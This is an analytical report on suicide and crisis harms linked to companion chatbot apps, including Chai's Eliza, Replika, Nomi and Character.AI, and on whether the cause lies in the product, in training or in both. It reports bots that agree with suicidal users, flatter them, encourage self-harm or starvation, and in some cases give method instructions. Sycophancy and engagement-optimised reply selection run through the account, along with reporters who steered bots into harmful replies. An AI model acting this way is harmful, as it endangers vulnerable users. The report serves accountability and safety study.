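# Crisis harms on small companion apps and what they show about the cause

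## The question and the terms it needs

A companion app is a product that sells conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) distinguishes these systems from task-focused assistants. A companion maintains a social relationship over time through memory, personalization and emotionally responsive language, and people treat it as a friend, mentor, romantic partner or listener. Its replies are written by a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Since 2023, families and journalists have linked suicides to chatbot conversations on both companion apps and general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

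In one early case, a Belgian man died after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the model behind Eliza descended from GPT-J, which a group called EleutherAI had released openly. GPT-J has six billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Frontier models are the most capable language models of their time, built by a few well-funded laboratories, and GPT-J was far weaker than those of its day.

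No frontier laboratory trained Eliza, so the case can't simply be grouped with the later ChatGPT cases as evidence about how frontier laboratories train their models. If a weak open model adapted by a small company can play a part in a suicide, then either the case has no bearing on frontier training, or weak and strong systems share some fault, which could lie in the models or in the products around them.

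"Be part of" is deliberately loose. The man's widow, who had read the chats, told reporters that he would still be alive without Eliza, but this is an allegation, not a finding. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes critics who regard attempts to blame AI companies as a moral panic based on thin evidence. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) concede that causality is hard to infer from anecdotal reports. They argue that the risk comes from a chatbot's tendencies interacting with a user's own biases, illness and isolation, and that the chatbot's limitations alone cannot explain it. Three of them also work for Google DeepMind or Microsoft AI. So the question is about the system's contribution to a crisis that usually had other causes too.

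### The parts of a companion app

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They train it by running a neural network over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error in each prediction. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a lovers' quarrel.

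Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text or feedback. One common kind, instruction tuning, uses examples of requests and good answers to teach the model to act as an assistant. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's replies and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model's parameters to favour replies that the second model scores highly. Frontier laboratories rely heavily on this stage. In a passage quoted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes fine-tuning as the part that turns "a predictive text model into an AI assistant". With Claude 3, Anthropic also began to train the model to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

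Companion companies fine-tune for other purposes. Chai's researchers describe their method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had led to bland replies. The method has no instruction-tuning step. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) find that companies in this business more often adapt an existing model than train one from scratch. The companies do this to get a consistent character and less restricted dialogue, including sexual content. Wei and colleagues warn that such adaptation may undermine safeguards in the original model. That risk does not apply to a pure base model, which has no trained-in safeguards.

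Wei and colleagues use "companion" only for apps like Replika, which typically offer each user a single persona. They use "character platforms" for those where users publish characters for one another. Here, "companion app" covers both.

A reward model is a second model that scores replies by how likely people are to enjoy them or continue the conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those scores guide changes to the language model's parameters. Chai instead used its reward model to choose each reply through best-of-N selection, in which the system generates N candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score. Chai's co-founders told Vice that the firm applied RLHF, but the published method omits the reinforcement step, and Irvine and colleagues present the method as preparation for that step.

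The score itself is a probability. Write *c* for the recent conversation and *r* for a candidate reply. The reward model estimates

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, c),

where y = 1 means that the reply was engaging. To train such a model Chai needed millions of labelled replies, and it took the labels from its users' behaviour instead of paying people to judge. In one version a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send two more messages and did not press the button for a fresh answer.

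The persona is the character the model is instructed to play, with a name, a history and a manner. On Chai it is a piece of text. Irvine and colleagues use "chatbot" for the underlying system and "character" for the same chatbot prompted to respond as someone in particular. Users could write their own characters by specifying the opening message, some facts to remember and a prompt to shape new conversations. Eliza was therefore a character running on a model that other characters shared, and a search for the name on the app brought up several versions with different personalities.

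A guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule outside the model that blocks or replaces messages. Dohnány and colleagues also count instructions hidden in the model's prompt, but the narrower sense is more useful for telling the model and product apart, since a model can fail to follow an instruction. The interface is the screen, buttons, notices and limits on free use.

### One message, from the user to the reply

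Suppose that a user of an app on Chai's 2023 pattern types, late one evening, that nobody would notice if they were gone.

The interface takes the message and may count it against a quota. A reporter who tested Chai found a free allowance of 70 messages a day and constant prompts to subscribe for 14 euros a month, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. If the app has a guardrail on incoming messages, a classifier then checks the message for signs of crisis and can answer with a helpline number before the message reaches the language model. Otherwise, the message goes straight to the model.

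The app then assembles the model's input: the persona's description, the facts to remember, as much of the past conversation as fits, and the new message. The language model continues this text one token at a time, picking each at random in proportion to its predicted probability, so the same input can yield different replies. Chai's system generated four candidate replies to each message. Generating more candidates led to longer conversations, but doubling their number also doubled the computation needed for each reply. For this message, the four might be an expression of pity, a declaration of love, a question about what had happened, and a suggestion to call a friend.

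The reward model then scores the candidate replies. The later version of Chai's model used only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, about 200 words, so anything the user wrote before that had no effect on the score. If previous users tended to leave after a suggestion to ring a friend, that candidate will score low and the app may send the declaration of love instead. Whether users do behave that way is an empirical question, but in either case the score includes no term for the user's safety. Chai tested the selector on some groups of users and withheld it from others, so it may or may not have affected a given chat from that period.

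An outgoing guardrail can still block the winning reply. Dohnány and colleagues caution that content filters catch only some overtly harmful messages, such as frank talk of suicide, and respond poorly to warning signs that build up over a long exchange. If nothing blocks the reply, the interface shows it under the character's name. The user's next action, such as answering, asking for another version or closing the app, can become a label for training the next reward model.

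### Alignment with whom

Alignment is how closely a model's learned behaviour matches what its makers intend and what is good for its users. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

Sometimes developers mean well, but training doesn't produce the behavior they want. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure. A human rater's thumbs-up only roughly measures what the developer wants from a reply, so a model trained hard to earn it drifts away from the developer's goal. Because raters like to have their views confirmed, training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or bad for the user.

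In other cases the makers get what they wanted and the user is harmed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six ways an AI system can favour one party over another, including favouring the developer over the user, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. By contrast, it says a system that favours the user over the developer might be well aligned with human values but not commercially viable. A companion app that kept encouraging lonely people to go back to their friends could well be such a system.

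Lange (2026) adds in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer keeps control of the persona, the memory, the thresholds for intervening and the engagement settings, and can revise any of them. A good reply at one moment therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer's choices as a whole serve the user.

In Chai's paper, Irvine and colleagues are unusually frank that they believe the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is its "level of engagement and entertainment". A model that keeps people talking is a success by that standard, but for users its success depends on whether more conversation is good for them. It may be for many people on an ordinary evening, but it may not be for someone in a suicidal crisis.

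### Three readings

The design reading is that product choices such as personas, missing safeguards and engagement goals are the main cause of the harm, and that the choice of language model matters much less. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan took roughly this view. He told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had worked to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging". Voinea and colleagues hold companies morally responsible because companies choose a chatbot's initial personality, can put topics off limits, and can monitor and correct the product after release.

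On the narrow alignment reading, the harm comes from how frontier laboratories train their models, above all from optimising them for human approval. An episode from April 2025 is often cited in support. The newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.

On the broad alignment reading, the harm comes from a failure that language models of every size share. The models tend to go along with the user and stay in whatever role the conversation has set, and developers have no reliable way to train this out. People often describe this tendency as a property of instruction-tuned models, which would make it a problem for anyone who tunes one.

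These can all be true of the same death. A model might be prone to agree with its user because of how language models work in general, more prone because of feedback training, and dangerous in practice because the app gave it the part of a jealous lover and had no crisis filter. Chai's reward model involves both training and product design, since learning from users' reactions is a training method related to the laboratories' own, while rewarding longer conversations is a product goal. The question is how much each part explains, meaning how far the harm would have fallen if that part had been different and the rest the same. The answers need not add up to a hundred per cent, because where a death required both an agreeable model and a missing safeguard, changing either would have prevented it.

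### Where the remedy would go

If product design causes most of the harm, the remedy is product rules, such as crisis detection, age checks, and limits on what a persona may claim. The Office of Senator Padilla (2025) took this approach in a letter to Chai's chief executive, asking what the company was doing to keep its products from endangering the mental health and safety of the minors who use them. Any companion app company could answer that question, even if it had not trained its own model.

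If frontier training methods are at fault, a handful of laboratories have to change how they train, and they are the right target for pressure. OpenAI has accepted some of this for its own product. In a statement quoted by The Independent, it said it needed to keep "raising the bar on safety, alignment, and responsiveness" as people turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But better training at OpenAI would not help users of an app that runs on another developer's open model, and a rule limited to companion apps would not stop a general assistant from flattering its users.

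The broad reading spreads the work much more widely, to everyone who trains or adapts a model, including firms as small as Chai, which had a handful of employees in 2023. Lange proposes dividing the duties according to control. Under this proposal, whoever sets the training objectives owes the user loyalty in setting them, whoever controls monitoring and the thresholds for intervention owes care and good faith, and parties that share control share the duties. For Eliza, that would put most of the burden on Chai, which fine-tuned the model, designed the selection of replies and ran the app, and less on EleutherAI, which supplied the base model. Lange leaves open who owes anything when people download an open model and run it on their own machines, without a company operating it for them.

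## The Belgian death and later crises on companion apps

Most of what is publicly known about the Chai user's death comes from one article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), which the Belgian newspaper La Libre published on 28 March, a few weeks after he died. The newspaper called him Pierre and his widow Claire, and she spoke on condition that nobody could identify their two young children.

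Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but after a disappointing publication he put the thesis aside and began to read about climate change. Over about two years this became an obsession. According to Claire, he stopped believing in any human solution to global warming and placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious and withdrew from his family. A year before his death, well before he had heard of Eliza, Claire persuaded him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything.

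Six weeks before his death he began talking with Eliza. He told Claire that it was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she shouldn't worry. At first she paid little attention, but then she noticed him typing more and more frantically, morning and evening, on his phone and laptop. She read the conversations, saved on both devices, only after he died.

The story reached the press through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School. Claire's father had seen De Ketelaere on television and wrote to her. She put the family in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview.

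### What the logs contain and what the widow concluded

La Libre's reporter had access to the conversations but printed only a small part of them. By the reporter's account, Eliza went along with Pierre's reasoning almost every time, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries. The conversations began with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about them, and later became stranger. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza told him they were dead. It also told him, "I feel that you love me more than her", referring to Claire. It promised to stay with him forever and wrote that they would live together in paradise as one person.

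The newspaper printed the last exchange word for word. Eliza asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and he answered that he had probably not been ready. He said he had been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he had taken for a sign from Eliza. Eliza asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. He asked for a hug, and Eliza agreed. At no point in the exchange did Eliza direct him to help or try to change his mind.

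The best-known detail of the case has weaker support. In most retellings, Pierre offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. La Libre gives this as Claire's summary of what she had read, without quoting Pierre or Eliza on it. Retellings have also rearranged the conversation. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* presents the line about paradise as the chatbot's answer to suicidal thoughts, while La Libre places it after the question about whom he loved more. The printed lines are bad even in La Libre's order, but they don't show Eliza proposing Pierre's death or how it replied when he first raised the idea.

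Claire is convinced that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that she had worried about his mental state before the conversations began, but still believes they made the difference. The psychiatrist he saw from time to time reportedly agrees. That opinion deserves some weight, though La Libre does not give the psychiatrist's reasons. The logs are good evidence of how the system behaved toward a man in crisis, but they are little help in judging what he would have done in the same six weeks without it, after two years of worsening anxiety and one visit to an emergency department.

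Journalists at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, who had known about the case for weeks, asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he took psychotropic drugs. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview. A grieving family's refusal is understandable, but it means that La Libre's account has not been independently checked on the points that matter most for causation.

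De Ketelaere read the exchanges too, and suspected that a person was involved in the chatbot's replies. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the early messages were standard for a chatbot but that later ones contained exclamation marks and phrases such as "Oh, God no", which she took as a sign that somebody was having fun with Pierre through the bot. She then joined the developers' online discussions and learned that they could not type replies live, although they could load human dialogue into a character. Her suspicion remains unproven, and a simpler explanation is that Chai's model was fine-tuned on novels, and such a model will write "Oh, God no" without human input. She also made the more useful observation that, after the word suicide came up, the conversation continued as if nothing had happened.

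Some early coverage blamed the wrong product. La Libre's introduction said that Eliza used "ChatGPT technology", and The Brussels Times headlined its article *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). The Brussels Times corrected its text on 29 March to say that OpenAI had not developed the technology, but copies of the article still carry the old headline. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who published a translation of the dialogue, pointed out that the bot was GPT-J.

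### Journalists test the app

De Standaard, a Flemish newspaper, tested Chai by creating a character called Shirley and talking to it as a depressed person would. Shirley tried a few times to cheer the reporter up. According to the translated exchange in the AI Incident Database, the bot then suggested quitting work, becoming a criminal and killing someone. The reporter asked whether that someone should be their own parents, and the bot proposed the reporter instead. Asked to confirm, it replied, "If you want to die, go ahead."

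The reporter steered this conversation a good deal, and one transcript can't show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply. The reporter's conversations about suicide are better evidence about guardrails, because the app never raised an alarm or mentioned a helpline in any of them. Chai did have a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off, so the company knew how to build a filter.

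De Standaard sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, Chai's co-founder. He answered that the bots were meant as friends, that the company had never intended to hurt anyone, and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning. Chai also told La Libre about the warning, which The Markup gives in English as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

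William Beauchamp, the other co-founder, had supplied an image of the feature at work, in which a user asked a character named Emiko what it thought of suicide, and the reply gave a helpline and called suicide "pretty bad". When Vice's reporter tested the app after the change, it still produced very harmful content about suicide, including methods, according to the report in the AI Incident Database. The warning could appear under a reply, but it did not change the reply or reliably prevent the model from writing such content.

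Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2024, Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, wrote that he had told a companion he had created on Chai that he was tired of living, and that it had encouraged him. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. It's unclear whether Chai had withdrawn the 2023 warning by then or had never shown it in Australia.

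### The Belgian complaints

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, met the family, called the death a grave precedent and set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's draft AI Act. Private citizens filed the formal complaints. On 15 April 2023, Pierre Dewitte, a lawyer, and De Ketelaere asked the Belgian data protection authority to investigate the app (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023, *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*). De Ketelaere had also brought the family to La Libre, so the complaint is not an independent source on the death.

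The complaint is about personal data. The complainants wrote that Chai's privacy policy did not mention that the company processed the content of conversations to refine its chatbots, although people were telling those chatbots very private things. They also described a public ranking of Chai's most popular characters by user engagement and average conversation length, so anyone who built a character could see that the company valued both.

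Dewitte, in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, explains why the complainants chose Chai from several possible companies. Chai relied on outside developers to build its bots and rewarded them for engagement rather than safety. In the complainants' view, this shifted part of the safety work onto people with no incentive to do it. Dewitte also quotes Beauchamp writing on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy.

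A second complaint, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), went to the federal economy ministry on 3 June and treated the app as an unsafe product. It asserts that a chatbot "contributed to a suicide", but relies on the press for this and adds no new evidence about Pierre. It also says that neither the website nor the app stores adequately warned buyers about false, sexual or violent messages, that minors could freely use the app although it was nominally for people aged 17 and over, and that the company offered no documentation of how the bots worked. The complainants doubted that Chai had assessed the risks before selling the product.

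Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024 after Dewitte's complaint. More than three years after the first filing, neither the data protection authority nor the ministry is known to have published a decision.

### Replika, Windsor Castle and a change of product

An earlier case involved Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka. On 25 December 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika girlfriend he had named Sarai. Prosecutors read some of the messages out in court. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, the bot replied that it was impressed, and in other replies it encouraged him to believe he could carry out his plan.

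Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, the first part to be served in a secure hospital. The messages are therefore among the best-attested in any of these cases. But the court had to decide on Chail's guilt and state of mind, and Luka was not on trial. The judge concluded that Chail had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The bot agreed with a plan Chail already had, much as Eliza agreed with fears Pierre had held for two years.

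Replika also caused a different kind of distress. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Luka from processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Dewitte recounts that Luka then removed erotic role play and later restored it for paying users. Some users described the removal as the loss of a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. The harm came from the company suddenly changing a persona that people had become attached to, not from a bot encouraging them to do anything.

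The Italian authority eventually fined Luka five million euros. *AI*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, traces the case to press reports and the authority's own preliminary inquiries, and lists breaches of rules on transparency, accountability and data protection by design. The fine does not show whether Replika had harmed a particular person.

### Nomi and other small apps

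MIT Technology Review reported in February 2025 on Nomi, a companion app from the small company Glimpse AI. Al Nowatzki, a podcast host, was testing how far his Nomi companion, Erin, would go. He steered the conversation into a story in which Erin had died and he wanted to be with her. Erin encouraged him to kill himself and, when he asked, gave explicit instructions. Nowatzki, who was never in danger, shared screenshots with the magazine. He later repeated the experiment with a second Nomi character, which then sent him encouraging reminders he had not asked for.

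It is hard to attribute those reminders to Nowatzki's steering, since somebody chose to build proactive messages as a feature. The company's response is also hard to attribute to him. When he reported the first conversation and suggested a safeguard, a representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the bot's language and thoughts. Chai's founders, by contrast, promised in 2023 to add a safeguard.

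The story also closely resembles Pierre's. In both, the fiction let the user and the companion be together after death, and the character's role was to want him there. Nowatzki set up that situation on purpose. If La Libre's excerpts are representative, Pierre and Eliza drifted into it in about six weeks.

No death linked to another small companion app in 2025 or 2026 has a comparable public record. The deaths that families and journalists linked to chatbots in those years mostly involved ChatGPT, and one involved Google's Gemini. One exception involved a companion persona, but it was run by Meta, a large company. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet the chatbot, "Big sis Billie", which had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. He had begun having episodes of confusion earlier that year, and his family had tried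 to stop him from going.

This does not show that small apps became safer, because ChatGPT has vastly more users and would appear in more cases even if each conversation carried less risk. A bereaved family is also more likely to find a lawyer or a reporter when the defendant is famous. The recent evidence on small apps is regulatory. Australia's regulator sent legal notices to four companion services in October 2025, and later found that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI had failed to direct users to help after detecting self-harm. In August 2025, 44 American state attorneys general warned eleven companies, including Chai, about harm to children. None of these findings or warnings involves an identified victim.

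### The suits against Character.AI

Like Chai, Character.AI lets users talk to characters made by other users, but it grew much larger. Most of the litigation over companion apps concerns Character.AI.

The best-known plaintiff is Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. She sued that October. According to her complaint, he had formed an intense attachment to a bot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and had grown isolated. In his final conversations, the bot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love", which is an ordinary line for a fictional lover but was alarming here because he had already expressed suicidal thoughts.

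Two other families sued in Texas in December 2024. One alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a bot told him it could understand children killing their parents. In September 2025 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado sued over her death in November 2023. They alleged that she had confided suicidal thoughts to a bot based on a video game character, while other bots drew her into sexually explicit conversations. She died before Sewell Setzer, but her death became widely known only later. There may be other cases from the same period that remain unknown because nobody checked the phone.

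In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that at this stage. She also let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in conversations. The ruling was important for later plaintiffs, but it did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would be enough for a case.

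Garcia's suit never reached a jury, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several other families' suits. Google was a defendant because, among other ties, it had rehired Character.AI's two founders in August 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The terms of the settlement are not public, and a company can settle for many reasons, including to keep internal documents out of a trial.

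The same month, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on behalf of the state, in a complaint that stayed partly redacted until October 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 that the attorney general had found. In one, a bot insulted a user who was worried about weight and recommended starvation. In another, a user wrote about considering self-harm, and the reply encouraged it. In March 2025, somebody emailed the company's help centre to report a bot that had mocked a user as a mentally ill kid and told them to kill themselves.

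If the excerpts are accurate, these replies are cruder than Eliza's. In at least the first and third examples, the bot is plainly hostile rather than too quick to agree with its user, which may be how its creator wrote the character. The complaint doesn't specify what the characters were, what came before the quoted lines or how old each user was, though the attorney general states that some were children. The company has since restricted open-ended chat for minors and added tools for self-harm and crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, which is mildly reassuring about the present but isn't evidence about 2025.

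The dates matter more than any single quotation because all these conversations took place after Garcia had sued and newspapers around the world had covered the case. The company had notice, but according to the attorney general, its bots still produced such replies.

Italy's data protection authority also ruled against Character.AI, fining the company 158,000 euros on 3 July 2026 and ordering it to change its practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. As with Replika, the violations concerned data protection law and did not require proof of injury.

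### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for reorganising or selling a company under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing to the families' lawsuits. The company's one-sentence explanation does not show how much of the trouble came from the lawsuits and how much from the cost of running the business.

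The bankruptcy court in Delaware approved the auction rules on 4 November (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Ten days later Character.AI named a one-day-old company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the opening bidder for its consumer app and user data, and tried to keep the owner's identity secret. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They argued that the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors.

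Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on 2 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The buyer intends to keep the platform running, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The transfer excludes the accounts of users under 18 and the associated data.

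The sale was not final as of 5 December 2026. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale at the end of the month. If the judge approves, the app will continue under an owner that has no record in this business but has promised to keep the existing safety standards.

### Has a court found anyone liable?

No court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death, whether it made a companion app or a general assistant. The Character.AI case that got furthest ended in a settlement. Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing has made a verdict against it less likely, because such a filing ordinarily halts private suits while the bankruptcy lasts. States can usually continue to enforce their own laws. Suits over ChatGPT are still pending. Nobody in Belgium is known to have sued Chai over Pierre's death.

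The evidence in these cases therefore has to come from the conversations themselves, and access to those varies widely. In the table, "published" means readers can see at least part of the conversation from a source other than a plaintiff's complaint; "described" means a journalist read the logs and reported on them; and "allegation" means the public knows the conversation mainly through a complaint, in which the plaintiff's side chose what to quote.

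| Date of events | App | Reported conduct | Outcome | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | Replika | Encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen | Guilty plea, nine-year sentence in 2023; Luka not on trial | Published in part: prosecutors read messages in court |
| Early 2023 | Chai | Agreed with Pierre's fears, spoke of being together in paradise, did not direct him to help | Two complaints in 2023, investigation from July 2024, no known decision | Described by La Libre; last exchange published |
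| November 2023 | Character.AI | Failed to get help for a 13-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts; sexual conversations | Suit in 2025, settled in 2026 | Allegation |
| February 2024 | Character.AI | Romantic role play with Sewell Setzer, 14, continued after he expressed suicidal thoughts | Suit in 2024, most claims survived dismissal in May 2025, settled in 2026 | Allegation, with excerpts |
| 2024 | Character.AI | Expressed understanding for children who kill their parents | Texas suit in December 2024, settled in 2026 | Allegation, with excerpts |
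| Early 2025 | Nomi | Encouraged suicide and gave instructions to a user who was testing it | No injury; company declined to "censor" the bot | Published in part: user shared screenshots |
| 2025 | Character.AI | Encouraged starvation, self-harm and suicide | Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, no known ruling | Allegation, with excerpts but little context |

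## Which language models the apps ran

The companion apps in these cases ran on very different language models, and the public record is much better for some than for others. This matters most for the usual form of the broad alignment reading, which covers a case only if the model involved was instruction-tuned.

### GPT-J

The model behind Eliza is the best documented, at least in its original form. *GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI's page for the model, reports that it has 6.05 billion parameters and was trained on 402 billion tokens. The training text was all English and came from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that EleutherAI assembled.

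Researchers usually estimate the computation in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-J this gives 6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion, or about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which is also the figure EleutherAI lists. Some AI laws use this quantity to decide which models they cover.

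GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, about twenty times as many as Eliza's model. GPT-3 was no longer at the frontier when Pierre died. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its training compute, so the gap in compute between Eliza's model and the best of the day was probably at least twentyfold.

The difference in test scores was smaller. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, so guessing gets 25%. GPT-J scored 66% and GPT-3 scored 79%. GPT-J was weak for its time, but it could write fluent English and keep a simple scene going, which is most of what a companion app needs.

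GPT-J can also take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, and the persona's description uses up some of them. Unless Chai found a way around this limit, the model could read very little of a six-week conversation when it wrote its last replies.

EleutherAI's page for GPT-J, *gpt-j-6b*, states that the model is not meant for deployment "without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and is unfit for human-facing use as it stands. Chai may never have seen that wording before Pierre's death. The page's change log records an edit to the section on use on 29 March 2023, the day after La Libre's article, and the section mentions ChatGPT, which did not exist when Chai began using GPT-J.

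### Chai's versions

The literature-tuned GPT-J in Chai's March 2023 paper may not have been entirely Chai's own work. Irvine and colleagues link it to lit-6B, which an account called hakurei had posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. PromptLayer's catalogue entry, *lit-6B*, lists the training set as two gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature, with annotations that let a writer specify a style or genre. Elsewhere in the paper, Irvine and colleagues call the model their own, so Chai may have trained it further.

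This training was still next-word prediction, on a narrower kind of text, rather than instruction tuning. The model learned to write the next passage of a story, and on Chai the story was a chat with a character.

No one has published which version Pierre used, and several are possible. His six weeks with Eliza probably included part of February 2023. A timeline on Chai Research's website dates the company's first in-house model to that month. That model also had six billion parameters, and the company credits it with 10% more engagement than the open models it replaced. Pierre may have started on an open model and finished on the in-house one. Chai also tested Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned by another group, on some of its users, and their conversations ran about 16% longer than those with the literature model.

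The in-house model's training data is unclear. Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had trained its AI on the "largest conversational dataset in the world", which suggests that the data was not novels. He may have meant the 50 million partial conversations Chai used to train its reward model, or Chai may have trained the in-house model on users' chats. Even training on users' chats would not be instruction tuning in the usual sense, because chat logs show what people and characters wrote to each other, not what a good answer would have been.

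The timeline helps explain why the founders told Vice that they had applied RLHF. Chai Research uses that term for training a reward model on user signals, and dates its first use of reinforcement learning on the language model itself to May 2023. If that date is right, reinforcement learning had not yet changed the parameters of any model Pierre talked to. However, the timeline comes from a promotional page written years later, and its dates may not be exact to the month.

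### Replika and Character.AI

Replika moved from a frontier model to a much smaller one. Luka had built the app on GPT-3, and by the end of 2020 it was moving to its own model with 774 million parameters, according to Time.Graphics, a timeline site that cites the company's slides and blog. An archived page titled *Replika* describes the app as running on a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2022. Neither source is strong, but both are sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the two accounts may describe successive versions of one design.

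Chail exchanged his messages with Sarai in December 2021, between those two dates. Sarai therefore probably ran on a model with at most a quarter as many parameters as GPT-J. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51% on HellaSwag, well below GPT-J's score. Luka fine-tuned its model for companionship, but there is no known account of it instruction-tuning the model.

Character.AI had far more money and expertise than Chai. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, came from Google, where de Freitas had led the design of the conversational model LaMDA, and the company raised 150 million dollars in March 2023. It pre-trained its own models, which is the expensive first stage of training. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview from around January 2025, Beauchamp says that Chai was serving a six-billion-parameter model and that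 its users asked why it was so much dumber than Character.AI's. He reckoned that Character.AI could spend a hundred times as much per user.

In August 2024 Character.AI said that many more pre-trained models had become available and that it would use more of other developers' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 13-year-old in Colorado and Sewell Setzer had both died before then, so the bots in their cases most likely ran on Character.AI's own models. The 2025 conversations in Kentucky's complaint could have come from Character.AI's models or another developer's.

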